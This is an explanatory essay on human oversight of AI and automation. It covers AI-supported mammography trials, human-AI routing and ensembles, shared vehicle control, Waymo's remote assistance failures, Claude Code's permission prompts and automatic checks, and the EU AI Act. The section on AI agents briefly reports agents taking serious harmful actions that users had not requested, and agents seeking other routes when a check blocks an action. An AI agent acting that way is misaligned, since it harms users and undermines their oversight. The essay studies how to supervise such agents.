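In European breast screening, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to reserve the second radiologist for the scans most likely to show cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

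1. Software scores each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist examines each scan that scores 1 to 9, and two examine each scan that scores 10.
3. The radiologists see the score. If it is 8 or higher, they first examine the scan unaided and then see the areas that the software has marked as suspicious.
4. Radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to have their scans read by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last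 one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI may not have reduced them at all. The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20%, and it showed that they did not.

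The procedure saves so much work because most of the cancers are in the small group of scans that the software scores highest. Among the first 80,000 women, only 7% of the scans in the AI group scored 10, but those scans contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group. A second radiologist would have had few cancers left to find in the other scans.

The extra detection is harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Many were small invasive cancers, which are usually worth finding early, but some of the others might never have harmed the patient. Sánchez's *Augmentation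 or erosion?* (2026) points out that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. Gommers was right to tell ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, but the study did not test replacing them. About two thirds of the readings in the AI group were of scans that scored 7 or less. Among the first 80,000 women, these readings found six cancers.

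Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, AI alone found 2% fewer cancers and one radiologist with AI found 4% more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This is some evidence that the combination finds more cancers than people or AI alone, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the radiologist's contribution is uncertain.

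Sorting by risk fails when the software gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer. Only one radiologist then examines it, and the score suggests there is nothing to find. Lång and colleagues accepted this risk deliberately, expecting low scores to prevent needless recalls and high scores to make radiologists more alert. But they warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the scores. The trial's radiologists were mostly experienced and all worked at one centre, so a hospital with less experienced staff might get worse results.

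### Sending uncertain cases to people

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still examined every scan. An organisation could save more work by letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence score is high and sending only the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues recommended something close to this for radiologists, who often misused the AI predictions they were shown.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested replacing an AI's answer with a human one when the AI was too likely to be wrong. The questions covered science, long texts, factual claims and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers took its most common answer and used earlier results to convert its confidence into a probability of being right. If that probability was too low, they used the majority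 answer from a small group of people instead, though in some versions they did so only if the people were confident enough.

On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the people alone 49.9%. The best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, or about four questions. If that gain is real, an experiment of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting it.

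The gain was small for two reasons. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfectly assigning each question to the person or the AI would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

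Routing a group of cases to people improves accuracy by

share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Sending people all the questions an AI is very unsure about can make the results worse. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, but people found them hard too and were right only 28.4% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with these questions. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People were mostly adopting the AI's correct answers, and they tended to favour its first suggestion even when the second was right.

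In the second method, the AI divided each question into about nine smaller ones, sent the ones it was unsure about to people, and assembled the final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 points on a set of difficult science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources. The method made no difference on the deception questions. People were supposed to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening.

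Neither method beat plain routing over the full set of questions. With the two suggested answers, the gain over AI alone was again 0.4 points, and with the smaller questions it was 0.3.

The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so specialists might add more. They would still need a better signal than the AI's confidence for choosing which cases to take, because if they took only the cases where its confidence was low, they would miss its confident errors.

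### Combining independent judgements

A person and a machine can also both judge every case without seeing each other's answer, so nobody has to know in advance which cases the machine will get wrong. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 40,762 physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

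Each physician or model produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Software matched different names for the same disease, then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight that reflected the accuracy of that physician or model, then added up the points for each diagnosis.

Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and a physician and a model have equal weights.

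| Diagnosis | Physician's rank | Model's rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 1st | 2nd | 1.5 |
| Heart failure | not listed | 1st | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 2nd | not listed | 0.5 |

The model wrongly put heart failure first, but its second choice, the clot, was the physician's first, so the correct diagnosis wins. If the physician had also put heart failure first and the clot second, heart failure would have won by 2 points to 1.

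A larger group gains more when its members' errors differ more. Suppose three sources are each right 60% of the time, and the group takes the most common answer, choosing at random if there is a tie.

| The sources' errors | Accuracy of the group |
|---|---|
| always the same | 60% |
| unrelated, but only one wrong answer is possible | 65% |
| unrelated, and no two wrong answers ever match | 74% |

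Open-ended questions such as diagnoses are closer to the last row. There are thousands of ways to be wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while correct ones match.

Physicians and models made different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it in 30–38% of cases, depending on the model. Two models were more likely to share a wrong answer than a physician and a model were. Adding one physician therefore improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Groups of several physicians and models did best.

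This is good evidence that a combination can outperform both people and AI, but the size of the gain in a hospital is uncertain. Zöller and colleagues combined existing answers to written cases that editors had chosen partly for their teaching value, and regard the improvements they found as an upper limit. The best model gained least from adding a physician. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study, so they may gain even less.

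### A second person to break ties

Asking several physicians about every patient is expensive. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a cheaper alternative for questions with two possible answers. One person and the AI judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person decides.

Under this rule, the AI loses only when both people independently disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h and all errors are unrelated, the two people overrule

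- a wrong answer with probability h²;
- a correct answer with probability (1 − h)².

Suppose two people, each independently right 80% of the time, overrule an AI's yes-or-no answer only when both disagree with it. They would overrule 64% of its errors and 4% of its correct answers. Because they are 16 times as likely to overrule an error as a correct answer, they would improve any AI whose odds of being right are below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. They would raise an AI that is right 90% of the time to 92.8%. One such person who overrode the AI at every disagreement would reduce its accuracy to 80%.

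| People's accuracy alone | Tie-breaking improves an AI that is right less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% of the time |
| 70% | 84% of the time |
| 80% | 94% of the time |
| 90% | 99% of the time |

Berger and colleagues tested the method with over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, covering skin cancer, faked videos, fake hotel reviews and other subjects. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When people received the same correct advice directly, they changed their minds only 34% of the time.

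The second person was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. People also tended to get wrong the cases the AI got wrong, so the errors were related and the limits in the table are too generous. Tie-breaking still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

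Tie-breaking by a second person fails when people have little ability at the task. In the hotel-review data, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a second person's judgment was little better than a coin toss. Some ways of showing people the AI's answers with explanations did better than tie-breaking on these data, and the AI alone would have done better than either. Tie-breaking also needs a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. A hospital could give this job to its most experienced doctors, who would then see only the disputed cases.

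### Sharing the controls

Independent judgements suit decisions that can wait for a second opinion, but a driver and a computer have to act together from moment to moment. One way to do this is to let both apply force to the steering wheel. A motor pushes the wheel towards the computer's planned path, and the driver can follow the push or resist it.

*Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) describes an experiment in which 18 people changed lanes in a driving simulator, sometimes while distracted. They drove without help, with steering guidance of fixed authority, and with steering guidance whose authority depended on muscle activity in the driver's forearm. The adaptive guidance lowered workload and the risk of leaving the lane compared with the other two conditions. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and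 follow the wheel.

A loose grip is a problem if the guidance stops. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) simulated this failure with models of three drivers who relied on the guidance to different degrees. Lane-keeping suddenly got worse, especially for the driver who relied on the guidance most. The simulation assumed that drivers need one second to adapt. At 108 km/h, a car that points one degree away from its lane drifts about half a metre in that time.

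Unlike these studies of shared steering, *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) compared shared control with automatic control. Twenty-four people drove in a simulator manually, with automatic speed control, or with a shared accelerator pedal that became stiffer or softer to suggest a speed. After eight minutes, the automation failed without warning and behaved as if the car ahead were a kilometre away. The automatic car accelerated by itself, while the shared pedal only became easier to press.

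A pedal controlled jointly by the driver and the automation dissolved traffic jams better than manual driving did. It was less effective at this than full automation, but it led to fewer unsafe situations and kept the driver involved when the automation failed.

Even so, drivers who get constant guidance may learn habits that don't suit a car without it. Some researchers therefore prefer guidance that acts only when the driver needs it.

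### Shifting work as the workload changes

In adaptive automation, the computer does more when the operator is overloaded or performing poorly, and less when the operator has time to spare. The aim is to relieve people at busy moments without leaving them idle for hours. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the American nuclear regulator in *Adaptive Automation* and found that this approach generally improved both performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators notice and recover from automation failures, though there was less research on this.

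Adaptive automation adds another feedback loop, which can oscillate. Suppose the computer takes over a task when the operator's workload rises above 80 on a 100-point scale and returns it when the workload falls below 70. If the task accounts for 20 points, an operator's workload of 85 drops to 65 when the computer takes over, rises to 85 when the computer returns the task, and triggers another takeover. Returning the task only below 55 would stop this cycle. Frequent switching would be harmful even if each switch were well timed, because people need time to pick up a task again.

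Designers can avoid switching by leaving the operator one step of a task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator while monitoring lights and gauges and attacking ground targets. In one condition, the computer did all the targeting. In another, it found and identified each target, but the pilot released the weapon. The pilots reacted faster to the lights and gauges when they released the weapon themselves, although they had more to do. Watching the computer act by itself apparently took more of their attention than releasing the weapon. The sample was small, and the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts beyond a few minutes.

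### Scheduled manual practice

Operators can also take a task back at set times, whatever their workload, to maintain their attention and skill. There is some evidence that this helps attention. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took over a monitoring task from the computer for ten minutes were better afterwards at catching the computer's failures. But there is little evidence on whether regular practice preserves skill over months or years. A trial of AI in colonoscopy could test this by having some doctors work without the AI one day a week.

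If people do worse without the machine, practising without it on real cases lowers their performance on those cases. Suppose AI raises doctors' detection rate by 4 percentage points but is unavailable 1% of the time, and doctors who never practise without it lose 6 points during those outages. Working without AI for a tenth of patients would lower average detection by 0.4 points and prevent a loss of at most 0.06 points. Those doctors should practise on recorded cases instead. For airline pilots, flying by hand in good weather adds little risk, and a loss of skill could kill everyone on board, so regular practice is much easier to justify.

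The practice also has to resemble the emergency. The co-pilots of Air France 447 would not have learned how the aircraft behaves at high altitude by making more manual landings.

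## What happens when a few people must answer for many machines?

A few people can answer for many machines as long as the machines need help at different times. Robotaxi companies have dozens of cars for every person on duty, and some programmers now run several AI agents at a time. If one event causes hundreds of machines to need help at once, requests arrive faster than people can handle them, and people must either delay their responses or respond without looking closely.

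### Remote assistance at Waymo

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody behind the wheel, and nobody elsewhere steers them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes what happens when the software needs help:

1. The car sends a specific question to a remote assistance centre.
2. A person there, a remote assistant, replies with information or advice.
3. The car's software follows the advice or rejects it.

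Remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so they can't help a car that fails to recognise a hazard such as a closed construction zone.

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars per assistant. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. A special team in the United States handles collisions and contact with emergency services.

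Some of this help is clearly useful. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had already braked by itself, so the assistant did not need to react quickly.

A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. The half-second round trip to an assistant abroad hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice, but it would delay every correction if the assistant were steering. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, that delay would add 86 degrees of lag, nearly all of the 90 degrees available, before counting the person's own reaction time.

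### What Senator Markey could not find out

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote assistants. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to disclose how often assistants help their cars.

The companies' answers about delay were also incomplete. Reported average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission matters most because its assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, a speed at which the car moves more than two metres in half a second.

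Frequent requests would not necessarily undermine the companies' claims that their cars drive themselves, as Markey's office argues they would, because a car programmed to be cautious may request confirmation of decisions it would have got right anyway. The missing figure is still important because it would show how busy the assistants are on an ordinary day, and so how large a surge they could handle.

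Waymo's published figures set only a loose limit on how often its cars request help. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles the fleet drives. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an assistant can give at most 120 an hour, so the cars can't send requests more than about once every three miles on average. The actual rate could be much lower, such as once every 300 miles.

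### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

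The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests, which created a backlog, and some cars stood in the street waiting for an answer.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, shows how this affected the emergency services.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation. A Waymo car is blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it. |
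| 3 to 8 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers call Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes. One call lasts 53 minutes, mostly on hold. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
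| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars had been operating in the affected area and had made a total of 1,593 stops longer than two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops, not cars.

In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on. Waymo knew of 62 cases in which its staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car, and two in which emergency workers moved one, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city does not know how long the stoppages lasted or where they happened, because Waymo has asked the regulator to keep those details confidential.

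SFMTA does not blame the robotaxis for everything. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. SFMTA also says the effects of the stranded cars can be hard to separate from those of the outage itself.

Many of the cars waited for answers in intersections and traffic lanes. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this may affect how regulators should classify such cars. On the industry's scale, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state by itself. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, which means it still depends on a person.

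### How the queue grows

The number of people needed to keep up with requests is

number of machines × time to answer a request / time between requests from one machine

If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each request help once every 30 minutes, they send 100 requests a minute, enough to keep 50 assistants busy. The other 20 cover chance variation, so if the requests are independent of each other, only about one in 200 has to wait.

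A blackout removes that independence because it gives many cars the same problem at the same time. If every car sends a request once every ten minutes, the fleet sends 300 requests a minute. The backlog then grows by 160 requests a minute at first, and Waymo would need 150 assistants to keep up. The queue starts to grow once the cars send requests more often than every 21 minutes.

The backlog's growth slows because cars waiting for an answer don't run into new problems. With these numbers, it levels off at about 1,600 cars, each waiting more than 11 minutes. Once the traffic lights work again and each car again needs help every 30 minutes, the queue takes about another 25 minutes to clear.

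But stopped cars can also generate requests:

- A robotaxi stuck behind another robotaxi may ask how to get past it.
- The traffic around a stopped car becomes more confusing for other cars.
- An answer that arrives late may no longer fit the scene, so the car has to ask again.

Smith saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. He suggests that a poor system for prioritizing requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by the shortage of assistants. For example, answering requests in the order they arrive may leave a car at the front of a jam waiting while assistants advise cars behind it that can't move until it does.

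The table shows the effect if each stopped car causes one extra request every 20 minutes.

| Minutes after the cars start asking every ten minutes | Cars waiting, without extra requests | Cars waiting, with extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 630 | 710 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 1,380 | 2,020 |
| 30 | 1,520 | 2,490 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 3,000 (the whole fleet) |

The extra requests form a feedback loop, and the rate at which each stopped car causes them acts like the gain. If each stopped car caused one extra request every 50 minutes, the backlog would level off at 2,000 cars. With one every 20 minutes, it grows until every car has stopped. This can happen even if every answer is correct, and the assistants work at full speed throughout.

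The real numbers must have differed from these assumed ones. Firefighters were sent to the substation at 2:18 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service about three and a half hours later. If all 7,000 crossings happened in that time and each needed confirmation, they would have added about 32 requests a minute. With the fleet's 100 ordinary requests, the total would have been about 132 a minute, still within the assumed capacity of 140.

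The average load therefore doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in short bursts, answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, fewer than 70 people may have been available, or the same cars may have sent repeated requests. Waymo has not said which of these happened. The best remedy depends on the cause. Extra staff would help if answers were slow, but reducing repeated requests would require changing the software.

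### Asking less

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars send requests to human operators. It updated the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts and let them cross intersections "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out.

In the example, halving the number of requests would help as much as hiring 75 more people. It would also help in some emergencies where hiring more people would not. Smith points out that if an emergency disables mobile networks as well as traffic lights, cars that need advice can't get it from anyone.

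Removing the checks takes away a human second opinion in unusual conditions. How much that matters depends on how often the assistants' answers changed what the cars did, which Waymo has not published. The checks mostly caused delay if the assistants almost always confirmed that a car could go, but removing them is riskier if the assistants often stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone. The thousands of crossings without an incident are encouraging, but some of those cars had first requested confirmation.

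City officials questioned Waymo at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," said Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo described better staffing for major incidents and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But it would not say how many staff it had added or when it would have the capacity to respond faster, and it would not commit to linking its software to the city's warnings to avoid an area.

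The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Asking less would relieve the hotline only indirectly, by leaving fewer cars in the way. (California has required companies to connect emergency workers with a person within 30 seconds since July 2026.)

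The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. If each of 4,500 cars asked for help once every 30 minutes, there would be 150 requests a minute, and 70 assistants could not keep up even on an ordinary day. Waymo may well have hired more people or reduced the number of requests, but outsiders can't check whether the margin for emergencies has grown or shrunk.

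### The school bus in Austin

A request can also do harm when somebody answers it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, as the law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so.
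2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus. A remote assistant in Michigan then answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was, so the person replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

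The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered as they did. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither is a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and in the companies' answers the licence problem comes up only for Waymo's overseas assistants. The stop arms were out both before the car sent its question and after it received the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden them.

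Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car didn't. A car typically requests help when its own evidence is weak, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer, and this safeguard is least reliable when the car most needs help.

If the assistant wrongly answers yes when asked whether a school bus is loading, the car waits a little longer, but if they wrongly answer no, a child may die. Suppose passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait. The car should then move only if the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. If the software puts that chance at 50%, and assistants wrongly answer no in one case in a hundred when a bus is loading, a single "no" reduces it only to about 1%, which is still too high. A second independent "no" would reduce it to about 0.01%, though two people looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

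Software alone has caused similar violations. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, two months before the incident in Austin. But an update that makes the car wait correctly doesn't prevent the violation if a person's wrong answer can still make the car drive on.

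The violations continued. The NTSB began investigating another one, which happened in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether the update had fixed the problem in 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after the update. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

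The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until the report is out, nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of the violations involved a remote assistant.

### AI agents that ask permission

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, for instance by editing files and running commands. Many ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings.

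| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action go ahead automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

(A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The experienced users in the first row had completed about 750 sessions.)

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in. But interruptions may have increased partly because users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action and can only interrupt it. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier. The data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

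Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so an attentive user might also approve 97% of them, and the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic tested this in an experiment described in the same article. It paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of an automatic check, a separate program that reviews each action before the agent carries it out.

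| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The commands that the check missed were also harder for the testers, who caught only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The experiments on second opinions showed the same pattern.

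People also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the loss of attention among people who monitored reliable automation in flight simulators, although here each decision required a keypress, which evidently doesn't ensure that people read the prompt.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and was announcing that the automatic check would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and programmers may be more careful with their own files. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A complete comparison would include the harmless commands that each side refused.

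Evidence from real use also favors the automatic check over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

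### Approving every step or stopping the agent

Requiring a person to approve every action can in principle prevent any harmful one, but the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of actions. Suppose a programmer runs four agents, each of which asks for permission once a minute, and a prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take 80 seconds of work per minute, so the job needs one and a third people, which matches the result from the robotaxi formula.

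Overload is harder to notice in programmers than in robotaxi operators, however. A robotaxi that gets no answer stops in the street, but a programmer with too many prompts can clear the queue in seconds by approving them all, and nobody notices until something goes wrong. Short waiting times are therefore poor evidence that a person is coping.

Interrupting requires less work, but the programmer has to notice the problem in time. They can do that if an agent spends half an hour on the wrong approach, but not if one command deletes a database in a second or if they are looking at another agent. In late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch closely.

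A system can also ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that used Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, a person would review 8 of every 1,000 actions. At 20 seconds each, that takes less than three minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take five and a half hours.

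This depends on software identifying those eight actions correctly and on people reading rare prompts carefully. The experiment gives only limited support for the second assumption. Even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

What operators are asked to approve may matter as much as how often they are asked. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because users know what they want to achieve. One decision about a plan also covers many actions. The 39% rejection rate shows that users don't approve everything out of habit. But many of the rejections probably concern taste or efficiency, so the rate isn't evidence that users catch dangerous plans.

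Agents can also stop on their own when a task is unclear, much as a Waymo car sends a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered a choice between approaches. These stops direct people's attention to cases where the software registers uncertainty, but not to errors it makes without registering any.

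Claude Code's automatic check, which became the default for most individual users in August 2026, combines several of these methods. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. This rule could produce a burst of prompts when something unusual happens, especially for someone running many agents on the same project.

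Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out, because the colleague might act on it before he could interrupt.

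## What do rules that require a human in the loop achieve?

Rules that require a human in the loop ensure that somebody is present, has authority and can answer for the outcome. Few require anyone to check whether that person improves the decision. Under a rule that requires only approval, a dangerous command would count as supervised even if a programmer approved it without reading it.

The best-known rules, Europe's AI Act and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, mostly require that people be able to supervise a machine, which is also less than people often assume. The operator is then "on the loop", meaning that the machine can usually act without waiting for them.

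### Europe's AI Act

The Act's rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
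- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

A developer can build a stop button, but whether a reviewer notices an error also depends on the reviewer's workload and how rare errors are. The article requires developers to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate" but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is unclear how much awareness of automation bias helps, since even experts become complacent.

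One clause does put people in the loop for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If their errors are unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25.

The second person's check helps less if they know the first person's answer or expect a match. The Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. Countries can also drop the two-person check in policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest.

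These requirements are not binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore use a hiring system released before December 2027 for many years without its developer having to meet Article 14.

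### Credit scores and the word "solely"

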